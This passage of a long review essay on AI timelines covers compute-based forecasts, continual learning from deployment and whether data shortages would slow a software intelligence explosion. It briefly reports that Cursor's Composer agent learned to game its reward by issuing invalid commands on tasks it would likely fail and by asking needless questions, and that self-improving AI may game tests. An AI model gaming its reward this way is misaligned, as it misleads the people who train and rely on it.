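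log(10¹⁴) ÷ log 5 ≈ 20 years

Such growth could not last that long. Suppose a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs $1 billion and, as Cotra assumed, a dollar buys twice as much compute every two and a half years. After 20 years, a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would still cost about $4 × 10²⁰, a few million times what the world economy produces in a year.

Growth may slow well before then. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI notes that once they have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

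Cotra assumed that better algorithms could cut the evolution requirement by a factor of at most 100,000 this century. That would leave 10³⁶ FLOP, a billion times more than today's largest training runs use. If experience-driven AI had to repeat evolution's search, it would be out of reach for decades.

### What evolution supplied

Few people think AI developers must choose between reproducing a child's learning and repeating evolution. A middle position is that evolution gave the brain useful structure, which developers can now get with less compute from human data or by designing it.

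Cotra suggests that babies may be born ready to recognise faces, to expect objects to have edges and to pick up the grammar of a language. A child's 10²⁴ FLOP would then cover only the last stage of a much longer process. Researchers would have to build in the same expectations by trial and error, or the model would have to use extra compute to learn them.

This would probably take far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, because evolution was not optimised to save computation. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its surroundings can feed, and an animal with a slightly better brain could still die of bad luck before it reproduced. Engineers can use smaller populations and tests that are less affected by luck. Cotra also noted that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution needed.

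This evidence has grown since. If evolution ran at 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the largest training run of 2026 used less compute than two minutes of evolution. AI systems now prove famous theorems, but they would be no more intelligent than the earliest jellyfish if developers had needed as much compute as evolution did for each ability.

Language models may get much of this from human text, which contains the results of both evolution and culture. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. Ord estimated that pretraining provides 3 bits per token, so about 2 billion tokens carry as much information as the genome, and developers train on trillions. But unlike the genome, which contains instructions for building something that learns, text mostly records what people learned.

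Cotra calculated that if the number of parameters in a mouse's genome determined the cost, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games quickly would have cost about $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed, which suggested that developers could not reproduce a genome's contribution so cheaply. She therefore gave the genome hypothesis a weight of only 10%.

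The middle position therefore supports a wide range of dates. If text supplies most of the missing structure, RL on top of pretraining may need little more compute than companies already have. Under Silver's plan to do without human data, engineers would have to supply that structure instead, and how long that takes depends more on ideas than on compute.

### Yudkowsky's critique

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method. He argued that the arrival of artificial general intelligence depends on three things: the available computing power, which forecasters can graph; how much people know about building minds, which forecasters can barely measure; and the computing power needed at each level of knowledge, about which forecasters know almost nothing. In his view, biology supplies one data point about the last of these, from a process that works nothing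 like AI research.

Yudkowsky draws an analogy to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently.

He also pointed to earlier forecasts that had failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain does 10¹³ operations per second, and predicted strong AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but strong AI had still not been built by 2010.

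Yudkowsky considered the evolution figure worse, because anyone could have predicted that it would be too high. Someone would re-run evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind. Knowledge accumulates, so researchers were bound to find a method that needed less compute, even if nobody could say in advance that it would be today's neural networks. He expected Cotra's estimates for neural networks to prove too high for the same reason.

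Her report did allow for progress by assuming that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that this treats new ideas as if they only reduced the compute that old ones need. The same assumption would imply that researchers with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 by using about 50 times as much compute, although in 2006 they were only just learning to train networks with several layers.

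In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. This works fairly well for the evolution estimate. If 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough in the worst case, and researchers keep finding methods that need less compute, the true requirement is probably lower. It works badly for the lifetime estimate, which is an upper limit only for someone who already has an algorithm as good as the brain's.

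The energy comparison seems too strong, because more computation has reliably improved neural networks, while more electricity helps only by powering more computation. But Yudkowsky was right that the compute needed depends on what researchers know, and this also matters for Byrnes's argument. Yudkowsky was confident that a well-designed mind could run on less computation than a brain uses. If so, a new method might need even less than Byrnes expects, but nobody can determine from the brain how much it would need or when someone will find it.

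### The report after six years

Cotra's median of about 2050 now looks much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander traces most of the error to the growth rate of effective compute. Her report implied that it would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year, which compounds to a difference of almost 700 times over six years.

Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of chips. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they actually improved by about 200% a year. Her main source was a study of how little compute researchers needed to match an image-recognition system from 2012. That was an easy target by 2020, and efficiency improves faster on harder tasks. She also rounded the rate down, and warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

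With algorithms improving threefold a year, 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. This is well above the adjusted lifetime median of 10²⁸, but no system has yet had the economic effect that Cotra meant by transformative. The 2020-equivalent figure is about a fourteenth of the median for a brain-sized network with a short horizon. At the recent pace, effective compute would reach that median in about a year, and the medium-horizon median in four to five years.

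Alexander considers Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis already refuted, because AI can do tasks that take people seconds and is moving on to tasks that take hours. He seems to confuse METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, with Cotra's, which is how long a model waits for feedback during training. Practice on short tasks might teach a model to do long ones. Effective compute also has not yet reached the amount at which the hypothesis predicts success.

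People still disagree about whether Cotra or Yudkowsky won the argument. Alexander credits Cotra with predicting that AI would improve smoothly as compute grew, and Yudkowsky with expecting earlier dates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* gives Cotra less credit. It describes models that reason at length as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they let companies improve AI without the usual increase in training compute. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it changes the long-run trend very little.

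Yudkowsky's general warning has held up better than Cotra's date. But he thought a date much before 2050 would probably require a new paradigm, and progress so far has come from neural networks trained with recognisable versions of 2020 methods and much more RL.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She had assumed that such AI would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, which would take expensive training over long horizons. She changed her forecast mainly because she came to think that AI could first automate AI research without this ability, and that more efficient learning would follow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year, and thought it much more likely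 within three to five years. By November she was arguing that AI had already made researchers several times faster.

### From compute to takeoff speed

Cotra's model predicted a date but left out AI's effect on its own development, which Tom Davidson's 2023 version added. In Davidson's model, takeoff is the period between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. As AI takes over more research tasks, effective compute grows faster, which shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

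The predicted length of takeoff depends heavily on the total compute requirement. With a median of 10³⁶ FLOP under 2020 methods, Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three. With a median of 10³¹, these chances rose to 40% and 70%. A lower requirement shortens takeoff because AI reaches the threshold while companies can still increase their spending quickly and chips are still improving. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless the requirement was at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

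The model's original median date was 2043. The forecaster John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's measured growth rates, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the date moved to 2030. This 13-year shift supports the call by Sarma and colleagues for independent researchers to stress-test compute-based forecasts.

Davidson's model cannot date Byrnes's kind of AI, because it has no term for an algorithm that nobody has found.

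## Learning from deployment and the growth of capability

People learn on the job, but a language model's weights usually stop changing at release. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience during use. Patel argued in 2025 that AI could not replace most workers without continual learning, and that AI might improve explosively once it could learn this way.

### Four ways to improve from use

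*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of job-like tasks, describes learning from use with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them, e is its latest experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. Developers have tried four main versions of U.

The simplest way to learn from deployment is to log what users do, filter the logs and train a later version on them. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes how Tencent's coding assistant does this. When the assistant suggests code, the software records the text just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, it treats whatever code is now between those two passages as the right answer. A second language model trims this to the length of one suggestion, and a checker removes faulty code and passwords. The assistant then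 trains on the result by ordinary imitation.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, whose work had not supplied the training data, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than Tencent's own habits. But the monthly gains came from engineers refining the filters, not from the system improving by itself. Its main training set had 50,000 examples, less than 2% of the requests it received in a single day.

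Cursor, a coding tool, applies RL to live outcomes instead. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example of the reward. Suppose the model should suggest code only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

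0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. In September 2025 the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to ignore. The model had mainly become better at judging when to make a suggestion.

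Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that does larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version every five hours. In a test on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

A third method leaves the weights unchanged and stores lessons as notes, past conversations or reusable procedures that the agent reads later. Commercial agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex already do this.

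The most ambitious method changes a model's weights during use. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and to graded answers. The model diagnosed its mistakes and edited the weights directly, without a training run. The edit raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 points, and accuracy kept rising over eight sessions. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or damaged themselves. The experiment is a proof of concept, but it relied on graded practice problems, which few jobs provide.

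### Patel's case for later dates

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that large companies were holding back from AI because it was hard to get normal human work out of language models, not because their managers were old-fashioned. He attributed this difficulty to the models' failure to improve with practice. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked. A model might pick up Patel's style four paragraphs into an essay, but it lost it when the session ended.

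He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. No student would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He would bet at even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person by 2032. Some of his podcast guests expected general AI within two years. He thought the growth of training compute could not continue past 2030, so if continual learning took longer than expected, the 2030s or even the 2040s might look fairly normal.

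In the same essay, Patel predicted very rapid change once AI could learn on the job. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy and combine what they learned, which no group of people can do. He thought such an AI might quickly become a superintelligence in practice without further algorithmic progress. In both his account and Byrnes's, a missing ability makes the date later and the takeoff faster, but in Patel's the speed comes from wide use.

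Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about the problem, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more optimistic. Kokotajlo replied to Patel that they seriously disagreed only about when AI would learn like a person. He gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected automated programmers to speed up the research. Patel adopted a similar view in November 2026.

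Greenblatt questioned whether people learn so differently from models. He thought people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, much as models do in RL. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but he saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it learned as much from each example as people do.

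### Whether memory and better tools are enough

Mowshowitz gave the most detailed reply in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He doubted the saxophone analogy because a language model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions before it starts, look up far more, build its own tools and retry from exactly the same state as often as necessary. If a few corrected paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, someone could save them and load them at the start of every session. Patel had also complained that a coding agent often undid earlier improvements after summarising its memory. Mowshowitz suggested explaining each improvement in a code comment, as human programmers do.

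He added that the comparison with employees was unfair because employers often spend years training people before those people become profitable. A company that spent as much on examples, tools and periodic retraining for one job might get a much better AI worker.

Tests in 2026 give this reply some support. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems sequences of related problems with hidden patterns to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels and inconsistent price formats, and scores more if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The benchmark separates learning from existing skill by running each system with and without its earlier experience:

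gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The best system achieved 25.4% of the possible gain by keeping its whole history in context. The same model achieved 18.2% when it kept its own notes, and ACE, a dedicated memory system, achieved 8.6% at the highest cost of any system tested. Long context therefore helped more than elaborate memory tools, but it still missed most of the possible gain. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback exposed them.

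*Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of learning, because an agent that cannot do the first assignment fails the task however good its memory is.

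Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested learning more directly by giving five agents a series of machine-learning problems and comparing each with a copy that started every problem afresh. The agents with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Experience saved time but hardly improved the final solutions, although the limit of 30 minutes per problem left little time for deeper lessons to make a difference.

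Agents have become much better at learning within a single long task. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, followed agents for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, with feedback from tests, simulators and graders. Agents that kept working with their accumulated experience did better than agents that restarted. Among frontier models released since September 2025, learning speed doubled about every three months, which would be a sixteenfold increase in a year.

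By late 2026, AI could learn a lot about the problem in front of it but carried much less of what it learned over to the next one. Newer models probably do better than those in the tests, but none of these results shows an agent learning a job over six months, as Patel's 2032 prediction requires. Mowshowitz is probably right that notes and long context can fix many of the failures Patel described, though they should help least with skills that people find hard to put into words.

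### A million copies at work

The pooling argument depends on how much experience the copies could gather. Suppose a million copies each work for one hour a day, and a person works 2,000 hours a year:

1,000,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours per working year = 500 working years a day

If copies of an AI system together worked a million hours a day, they would accumulate about twelve 40-year careers of experience every day. The benefit would be greatest for rare problems. A person would see a fault that appears once in 2,000 hours of work about once a year, but the copies would see it 500 times a day. For a problem that comes up every hour, the millionth example would add almost nothing.

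The figure overstates the advantage if models still learn much less than people from each example. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing. The million hours are then worth 1,000 human hours. Spread evenly, that is one useful hour a day for each of 1,000 occupations, while a person doing the job gets eight. If the model needed only ten times as much experience, each occupation would get 100 useful hours a day. Pooling therefore helps much more once models learn efficiently, unless lessons from one occupation also help with many others.

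Pooling what copies learn also helps less with the kind of knowledge in Patel's own examples. An editor's knowledge of one podcast's audience is of little use to an accountant, or even to an editor of another podcast. And extra copies can't shorten the wait for slow results.

### When the flywheel speeds up

A data flywheel is a loop:

use → data → capability → more use

The loop speeds up only if each cycle adds more than the last. Suppose 10% more data makes a system 1% better, and a system that is 1% better attracts 5% more use. That use supplies 5% more data, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on, so the total gain in data approaches 20%. If a 1% improvement attracted 12% more use, the successive additions would be 10%, 12% and 14.4%, and growth would accelerate until few potential users remained. Varied work, quick feedback and frequent retraining strengthen the loop.

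Adding more of the same kind of training data eventually stops helping a model. Dong and colleagues had to cut back on very short completions, such as closing brackets, because their model already knew them. But the model kept improving, with no plateau, as they increased its Python training data from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

Feedback can be misleading even when it is fast. Cursor originally discarded any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command. Because discarded attempts carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits. Engineers had to correct the reward both times. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result. Tencent's system would treat the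 code a programmer leaves behind as the right answer, though it may be a temporary fix.

Privacy limits the data further. Developers have to remove personal details and business secrets from logs before training on them. A hospital or law firm may refuse to share its logs at all, so developers could get the least data from the most valuable work.

New training can also damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "totally curable". For now, Cursor checks every new version of Composer for lost abilities before releasing it, which it could not easily do if the model's weights changed all day.

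### Gradual gains or a runaway leader

Learning from deployment will probably improve AI gradually at first. In June 2025, Patel expected companies to release a flawed early version of this ability long before AI learned like a person. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared its development to the slow improvement in how models learn from examples in their context, and he did not expect runaway gains for the first company that succeeded.

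The *EdgeBench* results also suggest smooth overall progress. Agents often made no progress on a task for hours and then improved abruptly, but their average score across all 134 tasks followed an S-curve almost exactly.

A sudden takeoff is more likely if someone finds a way for AI to learn as much from each example as people do. Since the largest training runs already use far more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, Greenblatt expected that a method needing no more computation than the brain would give companies vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. If the method needed far more computation per example, the gains would take longer.

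Whether one AI provider would pull ahead depends on how well lessons transfer between users. Dong and colleagues argue that user data give the leading product a lasting advantage, because a better product attracts more users. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, also expects persistent learning to change competition and tie customers more closely to their AI provider. A customer whose AI has spent a year learning its business would lose that experience by switching. But if the knowledge is useful only to that customer, it helps the provider keep the customer without improving the model for others, so several providers could each keep their own customers.

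User data have not yet been enough to put a company in the lead. Cursor had one of the fastest learning loops, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI on several independent coding benchmarks. Cursor had also trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of user data, since Anthropic and OpenAI have many users too.

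Suppose the leader has three times as much useful data as its rival, each doubling of data adds the same amount of skill, and both companies' data double every six months. The leader would then be about 1.6 doublings, or nine and a half months, ahead. That lead would matter little in a ten-year takeoff, but it could be decisive if AI went from automating research to surpassing experts in every field within a year.

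## Whether missing data would slow automated AI research

Learning from users takes time, and many organisations may refuse to share their data. Automated AI researchers might avoid this delay, because they would work inside an AI company and could make their own training data and practice tasks. If they could make enough, a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress without new hardware, would need little new information from outside the company.

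### Four possible shortages

The research organisation Forethought looked for a data shortage that could stop such an explosion. It examined four candidates and concluded that none would.

| Possible shortage | Proposed way round it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of examples of every job | AI first invents a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than people do | Four months to collect the data if everyone cooperated |
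| Ever-larger quantities of training data | Better algorithms reach the same ability with less data | Not significant |
| Data better than human experts can supply | AI thinks for longer, and practises on tasks that are easier to check than to solve | Each step perhaps 50% longer |
| Human writing about methods that AI has just invented | AI writes its own examples, or learns from fewer | A one-time slowdown |

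Forethought gives a hypothetical example in which data shortages slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Without the shortages, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With them, the two stages take six months and six weeks. Each stage takes 50% longer, but the second still takes only a quarter as long as the first.

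Forethought is less confident about the period before the explosion. Companies have plenty of computer code to train on but little data showing good research taste. If skills learned through RL transfer poorly between tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the research process. This could significantly delay a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), even if progress afterwards were almost as fast as before.

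Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives some support for a delay at this stage. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, said the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, the company needs people skilled at attacking them.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, expects data shortages to stretch takeoff by several years. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, he thinks, AI developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to train on them would fail. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in chipmaking, but a software-only explosion doesn't need new chips.

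### The paradigm tax

Forethought calls the shortage of writing about new methods a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer mainly from millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code that use it in different settings. They would have learned much less from the original paper alone.

Suppose an automated researcher invents a replacement for the transformer. At first, the only writing about the new design is the researcher's own report. The next model can train on that report, but one document among trillions of tokens will teach it little. AI could therefore match the best human researchers at improving transformers but fall behind them when working with the design it invented.

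People would have the advantage because they learn from fewer examples. Forethought estimates that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. If ten documents were enough to make a human expert competent with the new design, a model that needed 100,000 times as many would need a million.

Automated researchers could write those documents themselves. A million tutorials of 2,000 tokens each would total 2 billion tokens, less than 2% of what OpenAI's agents wrote while proving the Navier–Stokes result. Making the documents useful would be harder, because existing forum answers record what went wrong when thousands of people tried a method, and nobody has yet tried the new one. Agents would have to run many experiments with it and write up the results, using computing power that other research needs.

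Some designs also work well only in large models, which makes practice with them expensive. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises this problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. A company might avoid a promising design because teaching it to the next model would cost too much, and Forethought counts that lost opportunity as part of the tax.

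The paradigm tax has an upper limit, because once human writing is of no use for a company's methods, further inventions can't make it less useful. Better learning algorithms could also remove the problem permanently. Human researchers would also lack experience with a brand-new method, while thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at once. The tax therefore looks like a good reason to expect an explosion to start more slowly, but a weak reason to expect it to stop.

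### Who improved the training data?

Forethought accepts that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, a forecast of automated research depends on whether AI can keep improving data without human experts.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that between 2019 and 2025 better data cut the compute small models needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while better recipes for building models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, cut it 3.7-fold. The earliest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the latest drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a trained program to select the most useful pages.

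The gains from data and from recipes were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Patel infers that automated researchers could continue this work. In his account, the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic data, without needing expertise in other subjects. A researcher who knows no chemistry can still train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then see which does better on chemistry questions. AI could run many such comparisons.

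This is convincing for filtering, but filtering depends on expertise already in the text. The researcher doesn't need to know chemistry because the people who wrote the best pages knew it. Better filtering can bring a model's data closer to the best human work but can't make it surpass that work. The study is therefore good evidence that AI could automate catch-up, but much weaker evidence that it could supply data for frontier expansion.

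Its benchmarks would also have missed most of the value of specialist knowledge, because they tested small models on easy questions. Later stages of training rely more on experts. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour for demonstrations, and that Mercor, a marketplace for experts, had annualised revenue of roughly $2 billion by mid-2026. Mercor's revenue is higher than what AI companies spend on expertise, since it includes Mercor's margin and payments from other customers.

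Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can enlarge a dataset without making the model trained on it worse, though they have no particular reason to think it can't. Automated researchers would need to enlarge datasets this way once they had selected the best human text.

The public record since 2025 shows no stall in pretraining at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. The average loss per token fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

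LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary human research could explain the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so its new models in 2026 could benefit from two years of delayed research and unused computing power at once. Such a gain might not recur, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a data shortage had already stopped progress in pretraining, at least for code.

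### Who decides what counts as better?

Automated researchers would also need to know whether a new dataset or algorithm was an improvement. Patel recounts that Cindy Wu objected to the essay on this ground, arguing that the claim that AI will automate the data leaves out the hard part. Before AI can improve its score on a metric, someone has to define one that AI can't game. Wu considers this most of the work of building artificial general intelligence, because it means turning vague goals into targets and building the data and tasks to measure them.

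Patel replied that good measures already exist. Researchers can use a model's loss on text it has not seen, the number of open mathematical problems it solves, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could even train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity. He added that improvements found on narrow tasks often generalize. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it proved useful for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, but the methods now work in many other fields.

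Patel's own study illustrates Wu's difficulty. He and Han trained their models on different data, so they could not compare them by loss on one fixed text. They used benchmarks instead, which made the results noisier. Loss works well for comparing two architectures trained on the same data, but most of the gains in their study came from changing the data.

Unfamiliar video games seem a better test, since they are plentiful and give quick scores. The general relativity test would be easier to spoil, because automated researchers already know the theory and could adjust the training until the model reached it, without making the model better at discovering anything else.

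Existing measures may also fail when a new method requires a different goal. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a discussion that Patel hosted, gives an example from the AI researcher Charlie O'Neill. While DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games, Alec Radford chose to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill calls this a flash of human intuition that optimisation would not have produced. Loss on unseen text became the standard measure of progress only after that choice.

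Patel's reply is therefore strongest for improvements to current methods, and those improvements may be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Wu's objection matters more if AI has to find a method whose early versions score badly on every existing test.

### Practice for jobs outside the laboratory

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies a similar objection to the rest of the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed notes that, on one popular benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept. He expects AI that improves itself inside a data centre to become very good at tests without becoming equally good at real work.

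Reed also argues that efficient learning can't make up for data that don't exist. The internet contains billions of lines of working code, but its material on negotiating or running a company is mostly advice and commentary. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks simulations can't supply the missing data, because customers reveal what they want only when a company offers them something.

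Forethought responds that AI companies need a learning algorithm that works across fields, even if the skills it produces don't transfer. AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go, but the algorithm that trained it could also train a network to play Go. Researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as using accounting software or playing an unfamiliar online game. If it still learned quickly, they could try it on a few real jobs.

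Such an algorithm would need data from those jobs. If 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience in each occupation. Companies may refuse to take part for fear of helping their competitors. Forethought expects AI developers to offer them high prices or exclusive use of the resulting system. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

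The recordings would help most with jobs whose results appear quickly. Four months of video would show which decisions a chief executive made but rarely whether they were right. Reed's objection is therefore stronger for management than for accounting or customer service.

Missing data is a weaker objection to forecasts of TED-AI than to forecasts of rapid change throughout the economy. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI gives a system three months to prepare for remote jobs. An AI that learned as efficiently as people might pass that test before anyone had collected the data needed to deploy it.

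### How far a fixed stock of chips and data could go

Even with suitable data and measures, automated researchers might run out of good ideas. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the question in terms of the returns to software research. Forecasters estimate these returns with a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

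If r is 2, each doubling of research inputs has brought two doublings of efficiency. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research it can do. In a simple model, each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. With an r of 2, each takes about 0.7 times as long, so progress accelerates. With an r of 0.5, each takes twice as long and the explosion fizzles. The threshold is 1.

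If a data shortage made every step take 50% longer, r would not change, so Forethought expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Fixed compute could be a bigger obstacle. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some algorithms become more valuable in larger training runs. Past estimates of r may therefore attribute gains to algorithms that appeared only because compute was growing.

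Davidson thinks the effect is probably small and illustrates it with made-up numbers. In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company instead ran the new algorithms on the 2025 compute budget, the gain would be only 2.5-fold.

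The correction lowers r by about a quarter. That would not matter much if r were 2, but it would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that current estimates fall on both sides of 1, so even a modest correction could move r below the threshold.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about this feedback loop. In the November debate hosted by Patel, Erdil said the loop would start with a fixed pool of compute and, apart from synthetic data, a roughly fixed amount of data. AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use both, perhaps enough to make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. He gives it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts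 it above 50%.

Kokotajlo does not expect a fixed stock of real data to hold AI back for long. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Faster research would remove limits such as models' need for huge amounts of data, so they would learn far more from the same stock.

Erdil and Kokotajlo could differ this much even if they agreed about when AI will automate research. Suppose both thought there was a 75% chance of it happening within three years. If Erdil gave the feedback loop a 20% chance of going far enough and Kokotajlo gave it 70%, their overall probabilities would be 15% and about 53%.

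Patel and Han's results give some support to Erdil's caution. With the data held constant, better model recipes improved compute efficiency by only about 24% a year. If data efficiency improved at the same rate, closing a 100,000-fold gap with people would take more than 50 years, or about five if automated researchers worked ten times as fast. The comparison is rough, because compute efficiency is a different measure and the small models probably understate the value of newer recipes. But it suggests that Kokotajlo's forecast requires AI to find a much more efficient way to learn, not only to speed up the kind of progress researchers made between 2019 and 2025.

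## Forecasts that assume language models must be replaced

If automated researchers don't find a more efficient way to learn, people will have to find one. Researchers who expect today's language models to fall short have given dates for this case from about 2030 to mid-century. Most are based on rough judgements about how long a big discovery takes.

### Dates and reasons

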